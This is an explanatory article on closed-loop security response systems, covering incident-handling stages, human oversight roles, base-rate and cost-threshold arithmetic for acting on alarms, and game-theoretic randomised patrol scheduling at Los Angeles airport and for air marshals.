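# Closed-loop security response: how decision systems allocate security resources, act on threats and are overseen

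## What a security response loop is

A closed-loop security response system detects a possible threat, decides which resources to use against it, carries out or orders the response, checks the result and uses it in the next decision. Security teams use such systems to isolate computers under attack, police forces use them to direct patrols, and air-defence crews use them to assign interceptors to incoming missiles. These systems follow much the same cycle of steps, known as the response loop, though their equipment has little in common. The loop is easiest to see in an incident on an office network, because nearly every step is logged.

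### One incident from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, monitoring software on an accounts clerk's laptop logs 400 file renames within a minute at 02:14 on a Sunday. The software raises an alert because so many renames in so short a time suggest ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key.

An analyst then compares the alert with what the firm already knows. The laptop can write to the shared finance drive, and the clerk has no reason to be working. A nightly backup that renames files would be an innocent explanation. The current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends considering known false alarms of this kind before declaring an incident. No backup runs on Sundays,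 so the analyst declares an incident and marks it urgent.

The analyst could now cut the laptop off, suspend the clerk's account, take the finance drive offline, or leave everything running for an hour to see what the attacker does. Nelson and colleagues accept that some organisations watch attackers this way, but they warn that the delay can let the attacker reach other systems, and they want the legal department consulted first. The analyst isolates the laptop and suspends the account, but leaves the drive online because payroll needs it on Monday.

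The isolation succeeds, but the suspension fails because the response software lacks permission to change accounts. This kind of failure is ordinary. Alibaba Cloud's *Disposal Center*, the manual for the Chinese cloud provider's response console, lists missing permissions first among the reasons a task fails, followed by targets that no longer exist and blocklists that are already full.

Verification has to establish whether the order ran and whether the threat has stopped. A console can report whether the order ran, but someone has to check the network again to see whether the threat has stopped. That check must extend well beyond the laptop because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, teams that skip the other potential targets may underestimate an incident and let it continue there. The analyst finds the clerk's account active on a second machine, so the isolation order ran but did not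 stop the threat.

Adjustment happens at two speeds. Within minutes, the analyst suspends the account by hand and isolates the second machine, which starts another pass through the loop. Over the following week, the team grants the missing permission, lowers the alert limit from 400 renames to 100, and rewrites its playbook (the written or programmed response steps for one type of incident) so that accounts are suspended before machines are isolated. NIST's 2012 model left such lessons to a formal stage at the end, which suited a time when incidents were rare and recovery took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so in NIST's current model organizations collect lessons from every activity, rank them and use them to revise all the other activities.

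| Stage | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Raw events: file changes, emergency calls, radar returns | An alert |
| Assess | The alert and its context, including known harmless causes | A judgement of likelihood and severity, with a priority |
| Choose | That judgement, the possible responses, the resources free | An order: what to do, to which target, for how long |
| Act | The order | A change in the world, and a record of which steps ran |
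| Verify | Fresh observations | A finding: stopped, still going, or never a threat |
| Adjust | The finding | A new order now, or new rules and limits for later |

Texts translated from Chinese often call the handling of an incident "disposal". The word is a literal translation of *chuzhi* (处置), which means dealing with a matter until it is closed. Chinese police forces, including Shanghai's, use the term for attending to an incident, and network engineers use it for blocking an address or quarantining a file. One Alibaba Cloud manual uses both "disposal task" and "handling task" for the same record. "Response" or "handling" conveys the meaning better. In translated statistics, a "disposed" case is one that has been closed, whether or not anyone stopped a threat.

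### Two older descriptions of the cycle

Military writers usually describe the cycle as observe, orient, decide, act (OODA), following the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Observing corresponds to detection and orienting to assessment. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, still described the four steps as a straight line in 1989, and drew the loop only for his last briefing in the early 1990s. His finished diagram, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, with feedback returning to observation. It also includes a path of "implicit guidance and control" that goes directly from orientation to action without passing through the decision box, which is how a drilled crew or a machine with a preset rule acts.

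The other standard cycle comes from research on computer systems that manage themselves. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed attaching a manager program to each resource, such as a database or a server. The manager would monitor, analyse, plan and execute, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* summarises the four steps: monitoring finds symptoms through sensors, analysis turns them into a request for change, planning works out the change and execution makes it. The cycle can also properly end without a change, since the analysis step determines whether one is needed, according to the slides of IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004).

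Neither cycle has a separate box for verification, which both leave to the next round of observing. This works well enough in Kephart and Chess's example, where an accounting system installs five new software modules, tests find faulty output from three of them within minutes, and the system returns to its old version before searching for the cause. But an intruder, unlike a faulty module, may well try to hide, so security teams have good reason to treat verification as a separate task.

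### Alarm, recommendation, automated response, closed loop

The term "automated security" tends to cover four different things. An alarm reports that something may be wrong and leaves the response to whoever receives it. A recommendation also proposes an action. Software that ranks, recommends or schedules responses for a person who formally decides is a decision support system. In an automated response, the system acts without a person approving that particular action. In a closed loop, a person or system measures the result of a response and uses it in later decisions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on similar separations between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and add that each action produces new data for the next round.

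Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider having software open and assign a work ticket when certain alerts arrive. This automates some clerical work, but it is not an automated response because it does nothing to the attacker. They also suggest automating some containment, meaning steps that limit a threat's spread, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. These steps are automated responses. Nelson and colleagues ask that staff still be able to choose containment manually.

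A security response loop is closed if the failure of one response would change the next. This does not depend on how much of the loop is automated. Kephart and Chess expected automation to arrive in order, with systems first collecting information, then advising, then acting on lower-level decisions. A loop can be closed before any of these stages. For example, a police commander who moves two cars to a district after a run of burglaries, counts burglaries for a month and then uses the count to move the cars again is running a closed loop without automation. A login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords is fully automated, but the loop is open if nobody checks whether the locks stop thieves or only inconvenience users who forget their passwords.

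### Where the person stands

A person is in the loop if the system needs that person's approval for each action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person over the loop sets the rules beforehand and reviews results afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction between "in" and "on". It describes a weapon with a human in the loop as one that uses force only on a human command, and a weapon with a human on the loop as one that uses force under the oversight of an operator who can override it.

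An operator needs time and information to override a system. If the system fires ten seconds after displaying a target and the operator needs thirty seconds to check it, the operator cannot finish checking in time to decide whether to override. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is very limited.

Usage of "over" varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data-protection regulator, PDPC, treats "over" and "on" as one supervisory role, while DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* uses "over" for governance of the system as a whole. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because stopping a bad action and changing the rule that produced it are different powers, often held by different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction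 between real-time oversight, which can halt or correct a single output, and systemic oversight, which addresses patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign.

The phrase "out of the loop" seldom means that nobody is responsible. The ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, and PDPC describes its system as having the human out of the loop while the company continuously reviews the model. The staff who do that review are over the loop rather than in it, because trips are allocated too quickly for them to approve each one.

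### Feedback and its strength

Feedback means that a system's actions change its later inputs, and so its later actions. In the commander's case the feedback is steadying, because the cars leave when burglaries fall. If the commander instead counted recorded offences of every kind, the feedback would become self-reinforcing, even if nothing else changed. Officers on the spot would record more offences, the count would rise, and more cars would arrive.

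Much of a response loop's behaviour depends on *r*, the average number of further responses that each response provokes. For example, isolating a server may cause failed logins on the machines that depend on it, and those failures may look like an attack and lead to more isolations. In air defence, one side may treat the other's alert as a warning sign.

If *r* is 0.8, 100 initial responses provoke 80 more, which provoke 64, then about 51, and the activity dies away. The total is 100 / (1 − *r*), or 500. If *r* is 1.2, the rounds grow from 100 to 120 to 144, and the tenth further round has about 619 responses. If *r* is exactly 1, every round has 100. The total grows rapidly as *r* approaches 1 from below, even though the system remains stable. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total to 1,000, and raising it to 0.95 doubles it again.

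This is a simplification. No real loop keeps *r* constant for long, if only because responders run out, and an average below 1 still allows an occasional long chain. Also, *r* does not measure whether the responses were right. When a worm is spreading, the defender may need activity to grow, and a loop that dies away may be missing most of the attack.

### Three hard cases

Firewalls have blocked traffic by rule for decades, without a person approving each blocked connection. When a rule exists because someone judged certain addresses hostile, applying it is automated response by any reasonable definition, even though no artificial intelligence is involved. (A rule that blocks everything by default is closer to a locked door, since it assesses nothing.) Yet Kephart and Chess wrote in 2003 that humans still had to decide how to protect systems, despite firewalls and intrusion detectors. Both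 are true because the firewall handles each connection while administrators manage the rules, which puts them over the loop. They also close the loop, but only if they read the logs and revise the rules. The newer AI agents that contain attacks are automated too, but they judge more for themselves than a firewall does.

On Alibaba Cloud's console, a playbook contains trigger conditions, logical branches and actions. A person can start it by hand, or a preset rule can start it when an alert arrives. The rule-triggered version is automated. When a person starts the playbook, whether there is a human in the loop depends on what that person could see before clicking. Suppose the playbook isolates every machine that a stolen account has touched, which might mean three machines for a clerk's account and 140 for an administrator's. An analyst who saw the list of machines before clicking approved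 the isolations. If the playbook looked up the machines after the click, the analyst approved only the procedure, and the 140 isolations are automated responses that one person started. Approval has to match the scale of the action, especially when the action can't be undone.

Penalising people for departing from a system's recommendations can remove most of their influence over decisions, even if the system is still described as decision support. PDPC gives satellite navigation as an example of human supervision, in which the system proposes several routes and the driver picks one and can change course on the way. A patrol car could use the same software but log every departure from the route and count it against the officer at the annual review. Suppose the officer thinks the route is wrong on 20 of 200 shifts. Without the penalty, the officer leaves the route on 15 of those 20 shifts,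 but with the penalty, on only one. The share of routes followed rises from 92.5% to 99.5%, which looks like a small change in a monthly report, but the officer's judgement now has almost no effect on the outcome.

Formal decision support can therefore work as automation, whatever the job title of the person who "decides". A high acceptance rate is not proof of this, because the routes may simply be good. A better measure is how often people depart from a recommendation when they believe it is mistaken, but few organisations are likely to collect it. Gaube and colleagues mention a pressure similar to the penalty, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a machine's output. They also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. How many errors people catch when they are free to object is a separate question for experiments.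 Asking the officer for a one-line reason applies much less pressure, and would give the loop something to learn from.

### What runs short in each setting

On networks, the scarce resource is mostly skilled analysts' attention. A team that receives 600 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs 100 hours of work. Four analysts on eight-hour shifts have 32 hours, enough for 192 alerts. This is why Nelson and colleagues advise using software to filter events down to a number that people can examine, and ranking incidents by risk instead of taking them in order of arrival. Uptime is also scarce, because isolating a machine stops people from using it.

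In policing, the resource being allocated is officers' time in a particular place. Keeping one two-person car on the street around the clock takes 336 officer-hours a week, which is more than eight full-time officers before any leave or training, and a car in one district cannot patrol another at the same time. New hours become available each day, so a commander can change a poor deployment tomorrow, but cannot undo the stops that officers made in the meantime for the people they stopped.

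An air defence battery can fire each interceptor only once, even if the target turns out to be a decoy. If it has 16 interceptors and fires two at each target, it can engage eight targets before it reloads. The crew often has far less time to decide than the minutes an analyst can spend on a suspicious laptop, so it may have to fire before it is sure that the target is real.

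## When an alarm justifies a response

Responding to an alarm makes sense when a real threat is likely enough to justify the losses the response would cause if the alarm were false. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate both the likelihood and the losses, but people often guess them badly. Even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are nearly all false, and responding can still be worthwhile when an alarm is probably false.

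### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a network logs 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector flags 99% of the hostile events (the detection rate) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). On an average day, the detector raises about 20 true alarms and, because there are 999,980 harmless events, about 1,000 false ones. About 1.9% of the alarms are real (19.8 / 1,019.8).

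Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If *b* is the base rate (here 20 in a million), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of an attack by *d*/*f*, or 990. But the odds were about 1 to 50,000 before the alarm, so they rise to only about 1 to 50.

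Overlooking the starting odds is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the argument to computer security, using a small hypothetical site with the same base rate as above. The site logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Axelsson found that the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every attack, and 58% if it misses three in ten. With one per 1,000, at most about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every attack. Several of the detectors whose test results he reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

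Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were subjective and that the result depends on the unit being counted. An intruder who leaves ten records gives the detector ten chances. If a stricter detector catches only 20% of hostile records, and its misses are independent, it misses all ten just 11% of the time. Combining sources also helps, since a second, independent alarm that multiplies the odds by 50 would raise the 1.9% to about 50%. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The test covered one company and could count only known attacks, but the result suggests that the base-rate problem mainly limits what analysts can conclude from a single alarm.

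### The action threshold

Let *C* be the cost of responding to a false alarm and *L* the loss that the response avoids when the threat is real. Responding gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it does more good than harm on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The table uses hypothetical costs in thousands of dollars, with *L* = 20 throughout.

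| Response | *C* | Action threshold | Average result of acting on a 1.9% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0.1 | 0.5% | +0.29 |
| Take a shared drive offline | 1 | 4.8% | −0.59 |
| Stop a vital server | 50 | 71% | −48.6 |

The same alarm therefore justifies isolating the laptop, even though it is false 98 times in 100, but does not come close to justifying a server shutdown. Whether an alarm is reliable enough depends on the response being considered.

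*L* covers only the loss that the response actually prevents. If isolation fails half the time, *L* drops to $10,000 and the laptop threshold doubles to 1%. *C* can also rise when a rule applies to many alarms. Isolating a laptop after every alarm would cut off about 1,000 innocent users a day, or one in five at a firm of 5,000 people. The help desk would fall behind, and each mistake would cost more. If *C* rose from $100 to $500, the threshold would be 2.4%, and the 1.9% alarm would no longer justify isolation.

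Security teams often decide from a general distrust of alarms instead. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, where staff ignored an alarm from a new detection tool that had found the malware. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to the paper, this is not unusual, because most security operations centres (the teams that monitor an organisation's systems) avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. Distrust alone is a poor reason to hold back, because the threshold also depends on how much harm it would do to delete a harmless file by mistake, which is often very little.

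### When to investigate first

An analyst can check an alarm before responding, but the check takes staff time and gives a real attacker longer to work. Let *k* be the cost of the check and *D* the extra damage that a real attack does in the meantime. If the check always gives the right answer, checking first is worth *p*(*L* − *D*) − *k* on average. Acting at once is worth *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing is worth zero. Checking therefore beats acting at once when

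*k* + *pD* < (1 − *p*)*C*

and beats doing nothing when *k* < *p*(*L* − *D*). In words, waiting is worth it when the check and the expected damage from delay together cost less than the expected cost of a mistaken response, provided the check is worth making at all.

Suppose a ten-minute check costs $10 in wages and a real attacker does $5,000 of damage in that time. For the 1.9% alarm, the left side of the first condition is 0.107. The right side is 0.98 for the shared drive, so the analyst should check before taking the drive offline. For the laptop, the right side is 0.098, so isolating it at once is very slightly better. If the attacker did only $2,000 of damage in ten minutes, checking first would be better for the laptop too.

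These calculations assume that an analyst is available. Checking all 1,020 alarms would take 170 hours a day. The team of four analysts described earlier could check only 192 a day, and if it picked them at random, it would find fewer than four of the 20 attacks on average. Checking one alarm then means leaving another unchecked, and the chance of finding an attack in that other alarm is worth far more than $10. That favours isolating laptops automatically and saving the analysts' time for decisions about drives and servers.

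Checks also make mistakes. A check that clears 95% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones raises the probability that a remaining alarm is real from 1.9% to about 26%. That is enough to take the drive offline but not to stop the server, so the check helps with the server decision only if it leads to another check. An analyst's accuracy can also depend on how many of the alarms in training were real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained some participants on alarms that were 52% real and others on alarms that were 12% real, then tested both groups on a set that was 32% real. The participants trained on the 12% set caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than the other group.

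*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. In practice, much of the waiting happens before anyone looks at the alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, but an analyst did not cut the server off until 07:11. In between, the server made 1,069 login attempts on outside machines.

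The centre's automatic blocking had already stopped the attacker's scans of its internal machines, but a person had to approve cutting off the server, a more disruptive step. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour window. A rule that counted alerts per machine would probably have justified cutting it off much sooner.

### False alarms and workload in practice

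Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the centre, covering 2018 to 2022. From December 2020, when the centre had begun blocking some sources automatically, it logged about 25,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts and 49% from "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

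Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, which left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds per alert. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so having fewer alerts would not solve the whole problem.

The 0.01% figure represents 1,114 alerts, nearly all of which probably came from one incident, since the database break-in alone produced 1,101. The share of alerts that are real is a poor guide to the number of attacks. It also depends on what counts as real. A failed password guess is a good reason to block the address it came from, but not to isolate the targeted machine, since the attacker did not get in.

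The title figure of *99% False Positives* is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from one lead analyst, who told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his team's alarms were false positives and that they still had to look at them. He was estimating the share of alarms that are false, which is different from a tool's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. In the worked example, 98% of alarms are false even though the detector wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. The interviews suggest that most of the 99% were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a type of folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. In the study's small survey, another analyst said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while a third said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

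Newer research mostly tries to shrink the queue of alerts. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review 87 core studies, one of which reports 53% fewer false positives and another a 90% cut in analysts' workload. Only nine of the 87 used real alert data or an operational deployment, and they treat published results as upper bounds. Five of the core studies share authors with the survey, and excluding these reduces the field evidence on filtering from five studies to two. Better detection rules can reduce the load before any filter runs. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more work when they fail to separate successful attacks from failed ones or to limit repeated alerts, and that one centre could reduce the work without losing coverage.

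Language models can clear many false alarms, but they also dismiss attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model that reviewed alerts before analysts saw them cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected from the analysts' queue.

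Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how many alerts the analysts could have checked without the model. The test produced 114 alerts in about a day and a half, few enough for two people to check at ten minutes each, so the model saved them some work but missed attacks they could have caught. In the worked example, four analysts can check only 192 of 1,020 alarms. A filter with the same error rates would leave about 100 alarms, including nine to 13 real ones. The analysts could check them all and would find about three times as many attacks as they would by checking 192 alarms at random.

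High accuracy scores can hide the same problem. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 96% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, on a test where half the alerts were real. The model recognised every attack and cleared 46 of 50 false alarms. If it did equally well where only 1.9% of alarms were real, about 20% of the alarms it didn't clear would be real. On a second test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.1%, but that test contained only five attacks and the model missed one.

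### What the threshold takes for granted

Comparing an alarm with the threshold requires a probability, but many detectors only supply a score. A score is calibrated if, among alarms that score 10%, about one in ten is real. Scores are often uncalibrated because attacks make up a different share of the training data than of real-world alarms. If half the cases in a model's training data were attacks, a score of 90% means that the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. Where only 1.9% of alarms are real, the same evidence gives a probability of about 15%.

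A team can correct its scores by checking them against outcomes. If 200 alarms scored around 90% and only 12 were real, the team should treat a score of 90% as a 6% chance of a real attack. Low thresholds require the team to check many more alarms. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.5% of a class of alarms are real, it would have to review about 600 of them and find no attack. It also has to check a random sample of the alarms it suppresses, or it will never learn whether any of them were real. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that suppress alarms they classify with high confidence and pass uncertain ones to people, but warn that tired analysts may have mislabelled the data used to train these systems.

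Costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. *Markov Based Decision Support for Cost-Optimal Response in Security Management* (Hild, Ott and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype that recommends the cheapest response for sites such as airports. In a small example, most versions of its shortcut method came within about 3% of the lowest possible cost. But site operators were reluctant to share security data, so the inputs remained "an educated guess" and could be wrong by far more than 3%.

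Many decisions would stay the same even with errors of that size. For a 1.9% alarm to justify stopping the vital server, *L* would have to exceed $2.5 million, more than 100 times the assumed figure. The laptop decision is more sensitive to such errors, because the threshold rises to 4.8% if *L* is $2,000. No organisation acts as if a missed attack could do unlimited damage, although some people object that it can, and Ndichu and colleagues call its cost "unbounded". They also report that production systems typically tolerate missing up to 2% of real threats. An unlimited *L* would push every threshold to zero and justify stopping the server at any alarm. Where pricing a shutdown seems wrong in principle, as with a machine that keeps patients alive, a fixed rule against shutting it down makes more sense than a very large *C*.

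The formula also does not specify whose costs *C* includes. Suppose wrongly suspending a freelancer's account costs the firm $10 and the freelancer $300 in lost pay. If the firm counts only its own loss, its threshold is 0.05%. If it counts both, the threshold is 1.5%, and an alarm with a 1% chance of being real no longer justifies the suspension. Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar incentive in outsourced security teams, whose analysts pass too many alarms to customers because they fear fines or looking incompetent, leaving the customers to deal with the extra alarms. A firm can compensate the people it wrongly locks out, so that it bears their loss itself. Compensation works less well when the harm is wrongful suspicion by the police, or when the same person with unusual working hours is locked out every month.

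Base rates also change, particularly during an attack. Daily alerts at the Illinois centre averaged about 134,000 in the first part of the study and 25,000 in the second, with peaks when attackers scanned for newly discovered weaknesses. If hostile events in the worked example rose from 20 to 2,000 a day, 66% of alarms would be real, which is well above the shared drive's threshold and close to the server's. A team that still used last month's figure of 1.9% would respond too weakly during the attack.

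An attacker can also trigger false alarms to lower the probability that any given alarm is real. With 10,000 extra false alarms a day, only 0.18% of alarms would be real, which is below the threshold even for isolating a laptop. The tactic is older than computer security, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. A team can limit the damage by grouping alarms from the same source and keeping a separate base rate for each type of alarm, but an attacker who varies both the source and the type can still hide a real alarm among the false ones.

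## Allocating patrols against an attacker who watches them

Commanders decide where to send patrols before any alarm sounds, and a patient attacker can watch where the patrols go. An attacker who has learned a fixed schedule can strike safely in any gap, however carefully the commander planned the schedule.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had this problem until 2007. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, kept it in place all day and moved it around the inbound roads in a fixed sequence. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) adds that officers made some random changes but never used the same road two days running. Anyone who saw a checkpoint therefore knew that its road would be clear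 the next day.

Choosing the location at random removes this weakness, because the attacker can learn the odds but not the next day's location. The odds should differ between locations, since some targets matter more than others. Finding the best odds is a problem in game theory.

### Why it helps to commit first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. A security game is a Stackelberg game in which the leader is a defender who commits to a randomised schedule and the follower is an attacker who chooses a target. The schedule is a "mixed strategy", which assigns a probability to each possible deployment. A target's coverage is the probability that a patrol is guarding it at a given time.

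A small game in An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)* shows that committing first can help the leader. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both move at once, the leader plays A, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays X, so the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B, the follower plays Y and the leader gets 4. If the leader commits to choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the follower still plays Y, and the leader gets 4.5 on average.

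The leader can go further and play A two-thirds of the time, which makes X and Y worth the same to the follower. The leader then averages 4.67 if the follower picks Y, but only 2.67 if the follower picks X. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the usual solution to these games, the follower picks Y because it breaks ties in the leader's favour. The equilibrium also requires the follower to make the best response to whatever the leader commits to, and the leader to choose the best strategy given those responses.

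The leader can usually secure the same outcome without the favorable assumption about ties by accepting a slightly lower payoff. Playing A 66% of the time makes the follower strictly prefer Y and still earns the leader 4.66. When Taylor and colleagues changed the rule for ties in the airport's model, so that the attacker chose at random or did the defender as much harm as possible, the defender's results barely changed.

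In a security game, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a patrol is there. Let *c*ₜ be the coverage of target *t*. If the attacker gets *g*ₜ when the target is guarded and *u*ₜ when it is not, and the defender gets *G*ₜ and *U*ₜ, their average payoffs from an attack on *t* are

*A*ₜ = *c*ₜ*g*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)*u*ₜ for the attacker

*V*ₜ = *c*ₜ*G*ₜ + (1 − *c*ₜ)*U*ₜ for the defender

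With *m* patrols, the defender chooses the coverages, and the target *s* towards which they steer the attacker, to

maximise *V*ₛ

subject to *A*ₛ ≥ *A*ₜ for every target *t*, ∑*c*ₜ ≤ *m*, and 0 ≤ *c*ₜ ≤ 1

The defender looks for the coverage that gives the best result at the target the attacker will then prefer, using only the patrols available. A computer can solve this by taking each target in turn as *s*, finding the best coverage that makes the attacker prefer it, and keeping the best result overall. If there are several types of attacker, each type has its own *s*, and the defender maximises the average result across types, weighted by how likely each type is.

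### One patrol and three targets

A defender has one patrol and three targets, which are worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the first target is the more attractive, the defender should move coverage to it from the second, and the reverse if the second is. The best schedule makes the two equally attractive:

10(1 − *c*₁) = 6(1 − *c*₂)

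Since *c*₁ + *c*₂ = 1, the coverages are 62.5% and 37.5%, and an attack on either target gains 3.75 on average.

| Schedule | Coverage of the three targets | Attacker's best average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best random schedule | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0 | 3.75 |
| Random, in proportion to value | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% | 4.44 |
| Always guard the richest target | 100%, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Random, with equal odds | 33.3% each | 6.67 |
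| Fixed eight-day rota, five days at the first target and three at the second | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0 | 10 |

The rota gives each target the same share of patrols as the best random schedule, but an attacker who knows the rota can wait for a day when the first target is unpatrolled. The rota is even worse than never moving the patrol.

The third target gets no coverage because it is worth only 2 to an attacker when unguarded, and the attacker can expect 3.75 elsewhere. Any time spent guarding it would make one of the more valuable targets easier to attack. Taylor and colleagues cite similar work by the risk analyst Vicki Bier, in which defenders sometimes have to leave a target open to avoid driving attackers towards more valuable ones. With about one and a half patrols, the defender can reduce the attacker's expected gain from each of the first two targets to 2. Beyond that, the third target needs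 some coverage too, and with two patrols it should get about 35%.

### The deployed systems

ARMOR began scheduling vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles airport in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe how police enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams, the time slots and the days to schedule. Formulas based on police expertise then turn conditions such as traffic and passenger volumes, supplied by data files, into payoffs for each road or terminal. The model allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-funded groups. In the largest game, the police had 784 possible dog deployments and each type of attacker had eight options, including not attacking. The original solver, DOBSS, handled four types of attacker within 80 seconds, while an older method could not handle three in 20 minutes.

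ARMOR let officers force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots, so that police could act on specific intelligence. Frequent overrides, however, would undermine the randomness. In one example, two checkpoints cover three roads, with a 70% chance of roads A and B, 15% of A and C, and 15% of B and C. If an officer forbids C, the checkpoints go to A and B every time, and an attacker who notices can drive in on C. ARMOR therefore displayed a warning when an officer forced a very unlikely combination or forbade a very likely one, but the officer's instruction still stood.

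In the three-target example, if a commander overrides the usual odds one day in ten to send the patrol to the third target, the attacker's best average gain rises from 3.75 to 4.38. A single override based on secret information does not give the attacker this advantage, because the attacker cannot learn a habit from it.

In practice, officers hardly ever changed the schedules. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, but automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking) would produce the same result. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues write in *Security Applications* that the option to make changes still mattered because it helped persuade the police to adopt the system.

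The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in a pilot programme in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. Each marshal flies a tour that must return to its starting city and allow time between flights, so covering one flight can mean covering another. Jain and colleagues give the example of one marshal with two legal tours, one covering flights 1 and 2 and the other flights 2 and 3. To split time equally between flights 1 and 3, the marshal must always be on flight 2, even if flight 2 needs no protection.

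Staff enter the number of marshals at each office, the legal tours and the flight data. Valuing each of the 2,571 flights in a test week would have taken 10,284 entries, so the developers asked users to rate attributes of flights instead, which took 114 entries. There are about 17 trillion ways to place even ten marshals on 100 flights, which is too many to list. Jain and colleagues describe a solver called ERASER-C that stores one coverage figure per target instead. They also use it for ARMOR, but An and Tambe name a different solver, ASPEN, for IRIS. In tests with up to 500 marshals, ERASER-C took less than 15 minutes.

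Users of IRIS could edit a flight's value, reassign marshals by hand, or draw a new schedule from the same odds. If staff redraw until a schedule looks sensible, they are no longer following the odds the solver computed.

ARMOR and IRIS each choose where to place one kind of resource at a time. GUARDS, built for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had to choose among hundreds of security activities at more than 400 airports. In *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues modelled an attacker who picks a method as well as a place. If an airport did nothing but screen passengers, for example, the attacker could use a suitcase bomb or come in over the perimeter. In the model, each security measure the attacker has to get around makes the attack less attractive. In 2011 the TSA was testing GUARDS at one undisclosed airport, and An and Tambe later listed it only as a system the agency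 had tested.

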